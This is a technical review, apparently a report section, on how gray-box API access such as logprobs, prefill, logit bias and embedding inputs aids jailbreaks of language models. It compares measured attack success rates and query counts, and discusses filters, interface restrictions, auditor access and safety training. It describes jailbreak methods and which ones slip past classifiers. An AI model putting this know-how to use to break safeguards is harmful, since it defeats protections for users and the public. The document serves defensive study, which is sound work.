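At OpenAI, access depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Customers normally do not see this reasoning in full. When they asked the original GPT-5 models for logprobs, the API replied that reasoning models do not support them. Later models let customers turn reasoning off, and developers compared the results in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but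 requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now gave 20 alternatives while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed, so the errors look more like a fault than a policy.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all logprobs requests unless reasoning is off, and some GPT-6 models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. The release dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

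| Model | Released in 2026 | Can customers turn reasoning off? | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

The guide implies, but does not state, that the three models in the "Yes" rows return logprobs when reasoning is off. It does not mention GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, so it is unclear whether that model does too.

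Logprobs would probably tell an attacker less about a reasoning model even if OpenAI returned them. Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the reasoning and *a* for an agreeable first word of the answer. The chance of that first word is an average over everything the model might have written beforehand:

$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid x)\,\Pr(a \mid x, r)$$

A single call would return only the last factor, for whichever *r* the model happened to write. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's reasoning ends in a decision to refuse 98 times in 100, and *a* then has a probability of 0.001. The other two times it ends in a decision to answer, and *a* has a probability of 0.95. The true average is about 0.02, but each call would return either 0.001 or 0.95. To measure a small change in the average, the attacker would have to repeat the call many times, much as a text-only attacker does.

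xAI, the developer of Grok, withdrew logprobs more quietly. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, its API reference, older models return up to eight alternatives per token, but grok-4.20 and newer models ignore the request. A program that asks for logprobs gets an ordinary answer and no warning.

On 4 June 2026, while logprobs were disappearing, OpenAI began letting developers request moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer along with the answer itself. These scores come from a separate classifier that rates text for harm, similar in purpose to the one that Hayase and colleagues attacked in 2024. They help developers filter their own products, but they do not measure how close the language model came to giving a different reply.

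### Prefill and logit bias

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefill to jailbreak every Claude model they tested. Prefill no longer works on the current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API returns an error for any prefill attempt. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, already described this restriction as unchanged from Claude Fable 5.

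Smaller models are also starting to reject prefill. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, can reject it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn developers whose code relied on prefill about this change.

Anthropic gives vetted customers no deeper access than other customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2 but is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme. Like Fable, it rejects prefill and doesn't let customers turn reasoning off.

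In Google's API, a user prefills a response by ending the conversation with a model turn. Google stopped accepting such requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) date the change to 21 July and also apply it to the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

xAI lists the logit bias parameter as unsupported. OpenAI does not include it in the list of settings that developers must remove for GPT-6, so it is unclear whether the parameter still has any effect on these models.

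None of these documents gives preventing jailbreaks as the reason for the changes. Along with these changes, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped accepting custom temperature settings on many of the same models, which has no obvious link to jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 in response to a specific attack, in which Carlini and colleagues extracted a model's final layer.

Anthropic does explain a related restriction, on the encrypted blocks in which its API returns the model's reasoning. Customers send these blocks back so that the model can continue where it left off. On recent models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic says on a support page that this protects private information in leaked transcripts and hinders "distillers", people who collect a model's output to train their own. The second reason concerns copying rather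 than jailbreaks, and Anthropic gives it for the encrypted blocks, not for prefill.

GPT-6 Astra does not return logprobs and Claude Fable 5.2 does not accept prefill, so attacks that depend on those features do not work on them. Many closed models still accept images, so attacks through images remain possible.

### Open models on rented servers

Many companies run open-weight models on their own hardware and sell access by the token. Their customers may get logprobs, prefill or logit bias, depending on the host. In theory, these hosts are the largest source of gray-box access.

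Attackers rarely need gray-box access to jailbreak open-weight models, because they can download the weights. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have published the weights of leading models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 in 2025, so their API policies make little difference to a determined attacker. Someone with the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals. A private copy also has no external filter or account monitoring.

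The main reason to attack the hosted version of an open model is that it costs less than running the model yourself. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so an attacker would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A small company or a well-funded individual could afford to rent such a machine for a few hours, but querying a host is far cheaper. A hosted open model can therefore be gray-box in practice for a casual attacker, even though its weights are public.

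### Private versions of public models

The clearest example of gray-box access is a public model that a company has fine-tuned on its own data and kept private. A law firm might do this with its case files, or a bank with its procedures. Customers can download the original model but not the fine-tuned version they use.

The private part is often small. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

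$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 *W* holds about 16.8 million parameters. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. An outsider therefore knows the architecture, the tokenizer and nearly all the parameters, but not those in *A* and *B*, which make this model different. This is close to NIST's first example of a gray-box attacker, someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

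Whether the outsider also sees logprobs depends on how the company offers its model. A chat window on a website gives black-box access. An API for business partners may pass on whatever the serving software returns, including any logprobs, and the company may not have considered whether to expose them.

An attacker who wants general harmful information gains little from attacking a private version of a public model, because the public model already contains most of the same knowledge and its weights are easier to work with. The private version is worth attacking for what the company added, such as confidential documents or specialist knowledge. An attacker might also want to embarrass the company by making its assistant misbehave. Both are real risks for the company, but few evaluations of the attacks described above measure them, since the test requests mostly ask for general harmful content.

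### Servers that accept embeddings

vLLM, free software that many organisations use to run open models, can take vectors in place of text. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the manual page for this feature, it is off unless the operator switches it on.

How much of the prompt the sender controls depends on which of vLLM's two interfaces receives the vectors. In the chat interface, the sender supplies vectors for the content of a message, and the server adds the markers that show whose turn it is. In the older completion interface, the server adds nothing, so the sender has to supply vectors for the whole prompt, including the system prompt and turn markers. A gray-box user of that interface therefore controls as much of the prompt as someone who runs the model locally.

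The manual tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. vLLM's *Security* describes a second reliability risk. A message of a few hundred bytes can describe an array that expands to hundreds of gigabytes, so the software now caps the size. Neither warning mentions jailbreaks, so an operator who had solved the stability problem could reasonably conclude that the feature is safe to offer to untrusted users.

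NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for its NIM server software calls vectors "a secure alternative to traditional text prompts" because an application can convert sensitive text before it reaches the server. In the suggested design, a program between the customer and the server checks each request and converts the text. The *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, another NVIDIA product for serving models, makes the same argument, and the feature is also off by default there.

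The privacy benefit seems modest. If the program only looks up each token's row in the model's embedding table, anyone with that table can recover the tokens exactly, and the server must have the table to run the model on ordinary text. Sending vectors does keep readable text out of logs and away from casual inspection, but it also hides the text from any filter that reads prompts, the drawback described in the last section. NVIDIA's pages do not discuss this tradeoff.

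Sending vectors is cumbersome, which probably limits how many people do it. Dynamo accepts up to 10 megabytes per request, and its recommended format stores each number in four bytes. For a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, each token takes about 16 kilobytes, so a request can hold a little over 600 tokens. The same prompt would take two or three kilobytes as English text.

True gray-box access is rare partly because the sender needs the model's embedding table to produce meaningful vectors, and the usual way to get the table is to download the model. NVIDIA's example for NIM loads all of Llama-3.1-8B on the customer's computer just to use its first layer, so the customer already has the weights. The access is gray-box only if the operator runs a private model and shares just the table, or fine-tunes a public model without changing its embeddings, so that the public table still works.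 For Llama-3.1-8B, the table would be about 525 million of the model's eight billion parameters.

### Unprotected servers, tampered files and insiders

Some gray-box access results from operator mistakes. vLLM lets operators require a secret key, but its security guide warns that the key protects only part of the server. An outsider who can reach the server over the network may be able to run the model without the key and, on some deployments, change its weights, all without seeing the weights themselves. The guide advises operators to put the server behind a gateway that blocks everything customers do not need.

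The same guide describes an unintended leak. To save work, the server stores its computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the reply begins sooner. A customer who shares the server can guess the start of someone else's prompt and check the guess by timing the reply. With as few as eight tokens, the method scores 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is gray-box access in the literal sense, since the timing reflects the server's internal state, but it exposes other people's text and doesn't measure how close a model is to complying.

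Attackers who tamper with files act before the victim installs anything, rather than after, as is usual. *Embedding Poisoning* does this with altered copies of public models. The vLLM server is also vulnerable because, according to its guide, it loads stored computations from folders without checking whether anyone has changed them. People who publish tampered copies of an open model have white-box access to the model and usually no access to the victim's running server, so calling their access gray-box adds little.

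Insiders are harder to classify because, in a large deployment, anyone who can run programs on the machines can probably copy the weights too. When vLLM uses Ray to spread a model over several machines, it treats everyone who can run programs on them as equally trusted. A gray-box insider is therefore someone with narrower rights, such as an administrator who can load a LoRA adapter through the server's controls but cannot open the model's files. vLLM disables adapter loading by default and advises operators to keep it from end users. Outside testers have similar access by agreement when a company gives them logprobs or hidden states but not weights.

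The last column of the table is a rough judgement for late 2026.

| Setting | Who the attacker is | What they see or set | Why they lack the weights | How realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed flagship models | Any customer | Text, and on many models images; no logprobs on GPT-6 Astra, no prefill on Claude Fable 5.2 | The developer keeps them | Low: the access that published attacks used is mostly gone |
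| Older closed models, and smaller ones with reasoning off | Any customer, or only existing ones | Logprobs or prefill on some models | The developer keeps them | Real but shrinking, and the targets are less capable |
| Hosted open-weight models | Any customer | Whatever the host returns or accepts | They could download them but may not afford to run them | Common access, little need for it |
| Private versions of public models | A customer or business partner | Logprobs, if the company's API passes them on | Only the original model is public | The most plausible case, with a limited prize |
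| Servers that accept embeddings | A user whom the operator trusts | Input vectors, sometimes for the whole prompt | Often they have them; otherwise the model is private | Rare |
| Unprotected servers | Anyone who can reach the machine | Model output, and sometimes administrative controls | The files stay on the server | Depends on the operator's mistakes |
| Tampered model files | Whoever publishes the files | Code, embeddings or weights, before installation | They usually have them | A real danger to users, but not a gray-box one |
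| Insiders and invited testers | Staff or outside researchers | Adapters, logprobs or hidden states | Their permissions stop short of the files | Plausible where a company separates these rights |

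## How much the extra access adds to black-box attacks

A provider that stops returning logprobs still returns the text of the replies, so the protection this gives depends on how well attacks work with text alone. Researchers have studied this in theory and by running attacks with and without logprobs on the same models. Logprobs seem to reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but estimates of how much they raise the success rate differ enormously.

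### Information per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as a series of observations. Write *T* for what the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds, and *Z* for everything the interface returns for one query. The mutual information *I*(*Z*;*T*) measures, in bits, how much one observation reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*. According to their theorem, an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least this many queries:

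$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

If ε is 1 percent, the numerator is 6.64 bits. An attack then requires 664 queries if the interface leaks 0.01 bits per query, or 67 if it leaks 0.1 bits. Halving the leak doubles the number of queries, while halving ε adds only one bit to the numerator.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to jailbreak the models, extract their system prompts or recover text that the models had been trained to forget. Across these tasks, attackers needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with text and logits, and a few dozen with text and the model's full written reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the amount of information leaked. Attacks that only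 paraphrased the request repeatedly did not follow the rule, because they did not use the extra information.

Visible reasoning is ordinary text, so someone who reads it still has only black-box access. By these figures, a provider that hides logprobs but shows the full reasoning reveals more than one that does the opposite.

The formula works better as a rule of thumb for noisy signals than as a strict minimum. Suppose *T* is a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, and the reply reveals the answer completely. The reply then carries one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven. The theory also fits jailbreaks loosely. The reply already shows whether a prompt worked, but a jailbreaker has to find one that does, and how hard that is remains a separate question.

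The measured query counts depend on the attacks used, not on the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin used GCG, which normally needs gradients, and PAIR, a text-only attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply. Other text-only attacks might get more information from each query, so black-box attacks may need fewer than a thousand queries.

### Attacks with different access on the same models

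In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models. They used 160 questions that providers' policies forbid, in 16 categories, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The logprob-guided random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which later studies call LAA, had the highest average success rate, 87 percent, compared with 64 percent for PAIR. GCG, the attack with the most access, averaged 57 percent on the five open models.

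Chu and colleagues also developed prompts on the open model Vicuna and sent them unchanged to the other models, which requires no logprobs from the target. The difference between the last two columns below is therefore a rough estimate of what an attacker gains by running the search on the target itself.

| Target | No attack | PAIR | LAA, prompts from Vicuna | LAA, search on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
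| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 80% | 71% | 74% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31% | 48% | 21% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 46% | 36% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 41% | 35% | 55% |

Searching on the target evidently helps most where a ready-made prompt fails. The gain is 1 to 3 points on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than 50 points on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On GPT-4, PAIR beats both versions of LAA. The prompts from Vicuna did worse than the plain questions on all three Llama models, possibly because these models have learned to recognise jailbreak prompts as well as harmful requests.

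LAA's perfect score on DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that logprobs help, because a fixed handwritten prompt from a public website also scored 100 percent there without any search. The scores are also high partly because the models answered 42 percent of the questions without an attack. Many questions concern subjects that models discuss fairly freely, such as political activities, where the rate without an attack was 86 percent, compared with 3 percent for illegal activities.

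Park and colleagues, whose study of system prompts appeared in August 2026, avoided this problem by using 50 AdvBench requests that every model refused when there was no attack. They compared one attack from each level of access. The white-box attack, AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve handwritten prompts. These are the success rates with the models in their default state:

| Target | PAIR (black-box) | LAA (gray-box) | AutoDAN (white-box) |
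|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

The averages are 10 percent for PAIR, 69 percent for LAA and 35 percent for AutoDAN. This is the strongest evidence for a large gray-box advantage, but PAIR, the black-box attack, was a weak baseline. It depends on the model that writes its prompts, here a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unlike PAIR, LAA also starts from a detailed handwritten prompt.

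### Which attacks a filter notices

Chu and colleagues repeated their tests with eight defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that checks prompts for signs of an attack. The table shows average success rates. The figures for AutoDAN and GCG cover only the open models.

| Attack | Starts from a handwritten jailbreak | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
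| Fixed handwritten prompt | Yes | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP, a text-only attack related to PAIR | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |

Prompt-Guard made LAA, the most successful attack, useless on average across a set of models that included DeepSeek-V3. PAIR's success rate fell by only 8 points. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting prompts. Attacks that begin with a well-known jailbreak produce long, similar prompts that a classifier can easily recognise. LAA's prompts averaged more than 300 tokens, compared with 15 for the questions themselves. PAIR and TAP write shorter, more varied prompts in natural language.

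This weakness comes from the handwritten text, since the success rate of fixed prompts that use no logprobs also fell to zero. An attack that used logprobs to choose among natural-sounding rewrites might get past the same filter, but the study did not test one. Different filters catch different attacks, and one that looks for improbable strings of text cut GCG's success rate from 57 to 9 percent but left LAA's at 87 percent.

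### Text-only attacks are catching up

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) showed that a model's own statements can partly replace logprobs. Asking a model to rate its confidence did not work. In a test with images, where the researchers could check the ratings against the model's logits, the ratings jumped between a few values such as 0, 5 and 95 and missed small changes. Asking the model to compare two inputs worked much better. The comparisons were sometimes wrong, but right often enough to guide a search.

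They compared this search with a version of LAA that used logprobs, on 50 AdvBench requests and with a limit of 200 queries for the text-only search:

| Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with text only | Average queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
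| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

These query counts are far below the thousand that Kaneko and Baldwin measured for text alone. They are also far below the number needed to estimate small differences in probability by repeated sampling, which can take thousands of queries for one comparison. A text reply to a well-chosen question reveals much more than a refusal does, so the amount of information an attacker can obtain doesn't depend only on whether logprobs are hidden.

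Zhang and colleagues suggest that the logprob search did worse on GPT-4.1 mini because it pushes directly for an agreeable opening, which may trigger the model's defences. They give query counts only for their own method, so the experiment does not show which search was faster. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, judged the answers and may have accepted some useless ones.

The text-only method fails if the target refuses to make the comparison, as GPT-4o mini did in the jailbreak tests. It also needs a target that can tell two similar inputs apart. When the researchers altered pictures to make models misidentify them, the smallest model chose the first picture every time, whatever the order. Larger models in the same family did better at comparing, so the text-only search may become more effective as models improve. In these picture tests, logprobs gave better results on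 five of the six models that allowed both methods. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate was 96.5 percent with logprobs and 21 percent without.

Some black-box attacks need very few queries even without such comparisons. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 black-box attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, all with the same limit of 100 calls to the target. ReNeLLM, which uses a second model to rewrite and disguise the request, succeeded on 98.5 percent of requests to GPT-4o after an average of 3.8 calls, which leaves little for logprobs to improve. That average excludes calls to the attacker's own model, which may rewrite a prompt many times before ReNeLLM sends it to the target. But those calls use only the attacker's computing time, while repeated calls to the target can trigger rate limits or get an account suspended.

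The same study shows how much some text-only attacks depend on the wording of the target's replies. AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses the replies to choose its next strategy, succeeded on 92 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B but on only 38.5 and 16 percent of those to OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. He and colleagues think this may be because the gpt-oss models' refusals are very uniform. An attack that makes random changes to the prompt and ignores the content of refusals succeeded more often on these two models, at 92 and 71 percent. Logprobs should help most when refusals are this uniform, but the study did not test an attack that reads them.

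Attackers can also develop prompts on a surrogate model, as Nurlanov and colleagues did with RAILS, so they can use logits even if the target's provider returns none. The success rate of such prompts varies widely by target. Prompts that Chu and colleagues developed on Vicuna succeeded on 99 percent of questions to GPT-3.5 but only 21 percent of questions to Llama-2-7B.

### Why the estimates differ so much

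Three of these studies ran PAIR, a black-box attack, on Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on 4 percent of requests for Park and colleagues, 41 percent for Chu and colleagues and 79.5 percent for He and colleagues. LAA, a gray-box attack, succeeded on 90 percent for Park and colleagues and 55 percent for Chu and colleagues, so it led PAIR by 86 points in one study and 14 in the other. Comparing LAA's rate from Chu and colleagues with PAIR's from He and colleagues would make the black-box attack look better.

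The choice of questions explains part of this. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of Chu and colleagues' questions without an attack and none of Park and colleagues', so PAIR added a similar amount in both studies, 2 points in one and 4 in the other. The choice of questions doesn't explain why LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 88 percent in Chu and colleagues' study and 2 percent in Park and colleagues'. Park and colleagues found that ordinary system prompts could produce a difference this large. LAA's success rate rose from 2 to 86 percent when they used a prompt, shared online, that tells the model to act as a creative writing coach.

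The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With *p* at 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent for one attempt and about 60 percent for 90. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out rules for fair comparison, but it allows 80 queries per run for black-box attacks written by a language model and 15 for prompts transferred from white-box attacks. The query limit can even change which of two attacks does better. He et al. found that TAP succeeded more often than random changes after five calls to Llama-3.1-8B (60.5 percent against 43.5 percent), but less often after 100 (91.5 percent against 96 percent).

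Repeating a harmful request can work without any jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and at a common default temperature. Half of the requests succeeded at least once according to a Qwen3 judge, and about 42 percent did according to an informal check by hand. A gray-box attack that uses hundreds of queries should have to beat this baseline rather than the success rate of a single request.

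The choice of judge can change which level of access appears more effective. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in three ways. With Qwen3 as the judge, a black-box attack that rephrases requests persuasively had a success rate of 52.7 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for GCG. With a trained classifier, the rates were 6.7 and 21.3 percent. Qwen3 may have favoured the black-box attack because it also wrote that attack's prompts.

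Phrase lists produce even larger errors. Translating requests into little-used languages had a success rate of 96 percent when measured with a phrase list and 2.7 percent when measured with the Qwen3 judge. Many of the supposed successes on Vicuna were only translations of the request back into English. Park and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdicts on 92 answers, and a phrase list matched them on 62. The phrase list wrongly counted more than half of the harmless answers as jailbreaks.

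Handwritten prompts make it hard to tell how much of a gray-box attack's success comes from logprobs. LAA uses both, and in its original experiments the handwritten prompt alone accounted for anywhere from none to all of the attack's success. The text-only search of Zhang and colleagues used the same handwritten prompts. When they replaced these with random text, success stayed at 100 percent on Llama-3.1-70B but fell from 100 to 78 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fair test would give gray-box and black-box attacks the same starting prompt, number of queries and judge. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this and found little difference on three of the four models where they could run both.

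None of these studies compares jailbreaks with and without logprobs on a model released after April 2025. Outside researchers can't run that comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because those models don't return logprobs, but they could run it on recent open-weight models.

Most of the success rates come from models without the filters that commercial services use, and filters can completely change how the attacks rank. With all eight of Chu and colleagues' defences in place, TAP still succeeded 19 percent of the time and LAA almost never did. Deployed filters can stop most black-box attacks too, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that one automated black-box attack got 92 to 100 percent of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

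## Defences and what they cost

A provider can restrict what its interface accepts and returns, train the model to resist attacks, and run separate classifiers on prompts and answers. Interface restrictions mainly burden developers and auditors, while training and classifiers mainly burden users, some of whom have harmless requests refused.

### Restricting the interface

Carlini and colleagues listed several ways to stop their attack, which extracted a model's final layer. They did not test these measures against jailbreaks, so the third column below is an inference from how the published jailbreaks work.

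| Change to the API or model | Effect on extracting the final layer | Likely effect on gray-box jailbreaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the attack | Removes one form of write access | Developers lose a way to constrain or adjust answers |
| Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Stops the attack | Narrows write access | Keeps only some of the legitimate uses |
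| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Little against searches that need only logprobs | Small |
| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Can hide the model's true width | Little, since a search keeps changing the prompt | The provider must track prompts across all users, which threatens privacy |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered layer less accurate | Depends on the amount of noise | Less accurate numbers for everyone |
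| Split or widen the final layer | Breaks the calculation or gives a false width | None | Extra computation |
| Look for suspicious patterns of queries | Uncertain, since attackers often evade such detectors | Could catch long searches | Monitoring of customers |

If an API removes logprobs but keeps logit bias, an attacker can still recover every logit by repeatedly raising the scores of many tokens at once and seeing which one the model picks. If users can adjust 300 tokens, each one-token reply carries at most about 8.2 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 300). If a logit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 100, finding it to 18 binary places takes about 24.6 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 100 + 18), so the attacker needs at least about three queries per logit. The best method that Carlini and colleagues found without logprobs needed 3.7, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five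 logprobs.

They also warned that unrestricted temperature settings could leak logits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently limited temperature, possibly for this reason, although none of them has said so.

Rounding and noise are less drastic than removal, but small amounts give little protection. In the earlier example, rewording a question lowers the probability of "Blue" from 0.98 to 0.97. Suppose the only other possible answer is "The".

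| Token | Logprob, first wording | Logprob, second wording | Both rounded to one decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.020 | −0.030 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| The | −3.912 | −3.507 | −3.9 and −3.5 |

Rounding hides the change in the likely token but not in the unlikely one, whose probability rose by half. Now suppose the API instead adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every logprob. To detect a difference *d* at two standard errors, the user must average

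$$n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

queries of each wording. The difference for "The" is 0.405, so one query is enough when σ is 0.1, and about 49 are enough when σ is 1. Noise of that size would make the numbers nearly useless to honest customers, since a true probability of 0.8 percent would often come back as 0.3 or 2.2 percent. Noise that stays the same whenever a prompt repeats, as in the simulation by Carlini and colleagues, is better because averaging does not remove it.

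Experiments also suggest that small errors offer little protection. Hayase and colleagues' attack succeeded even though OpenAI's logprobs already varied between identical queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the precision of Llama-7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and 4, which adds rounding errors throughout the model. They still recovered the hidden size with the same number of queries.

Refusing embedding inputs is simpler and blocks attacks that send vectors directly. It removes only the fine control that Yang and colleagues wanted for business customers. Attackers can still influence the model's vectors through image inputs, which few providers would give up.

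Under all of these restrictions, attackers can still learn from the model's text. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks still worked without logits, though they needed about ten times as many queries. The search that uses a model's comparisons of two prompts needed far fewer queries, and attackers can always read the logits of a surrogate model. The restrictions therefore make attacks slower and less reliable, and they help most when a model gives the same refusal to everything.

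### What developers and auditors lose

A developer who uses logprobs as confidence scores can instead ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In Google's restaurant example, Gemini gave "Neutral" a probability of 97.9 percent. If the developer asks ten times, all ten answers will agree about 81 percent of the time. If the leading label has a probability of only 55 percent, all ten will agree about once in 400 attempts. Ten calls are enough to pick out most doubtful cases, at up to ten times the price. Removing logprobs usually hurts the attacker more than the developer, because the developer needs only a rough estimate, while an attacker's search often depends on small differences.

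Outside auditors, like attackers, look for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who sees no harmful answers in 1,000 samples can rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent, and a lower rate could still produce thousands of harmful answers from a widely used model. With logprobs, the auditor can directly calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer, though not the total probability of all the ways of wording it.

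In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that the problem goes beyond sample size. There are so many possible prompts that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the cause. Black-box auditors also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter around it, and they can't run attacks that depend on token probabilities, gradients or hidden states.

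One example is a test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers to a limited set of users. An auditor with access to hidden states can train a classifier to guess a user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's views.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position. It calls black-box access the minimum for a useful audit and argues that whether an auditor needs more depends on the question. New York City, for example, requires bias audits that compare how often automated hiring tools select people from different groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates from outputs alone. Questions about privacy, or about whether a model has really forgotten something, may require more access. Resistance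 to jailbreaks seems to belong with these questions, because an auditor is looking for the worst case, which is hard to infer from an average.

Companies can give auditors access that they withhold from customers. Casper and colleagues suggest visits to secure sites, confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing, and research APIs that run an auditor's tests on the developer's servers. These APIs still need careful design, because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

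The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a standard in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, with black-box access for minor updates, gray-box access for models much more capable than their predecessors, and white-box access for the largest advances. Their gray-box level includes logprobs, hidden states and the verdicts of safety classifiers. They acknowledge that an evaluator could use logprobs to work out a model's size, but think that technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

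### Safety training beyond the first tokens

Developers can train a model to refuse even when an attacker has written the start of its answer. To retrain Llama-2-7B-Chat in this way, Qi and colleagues used 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The training minimised

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

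where π is the model's probability and *h*<sub>≤*k*</sub> is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time *k* was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number up to 100, so the model learned to refuse after a harmful start. The second term trained the model to keep giving its original answers *y*′ to harmless requests *x*′.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
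|---|---|---|
| Prewritten opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The largest fall is in the last row, which covers attackers who can change settings such as temperature. Retraining reduced general quality only slightly. When a judge compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the original Llama won 51.8 percent of the time and the retrained version 49.5 percent.

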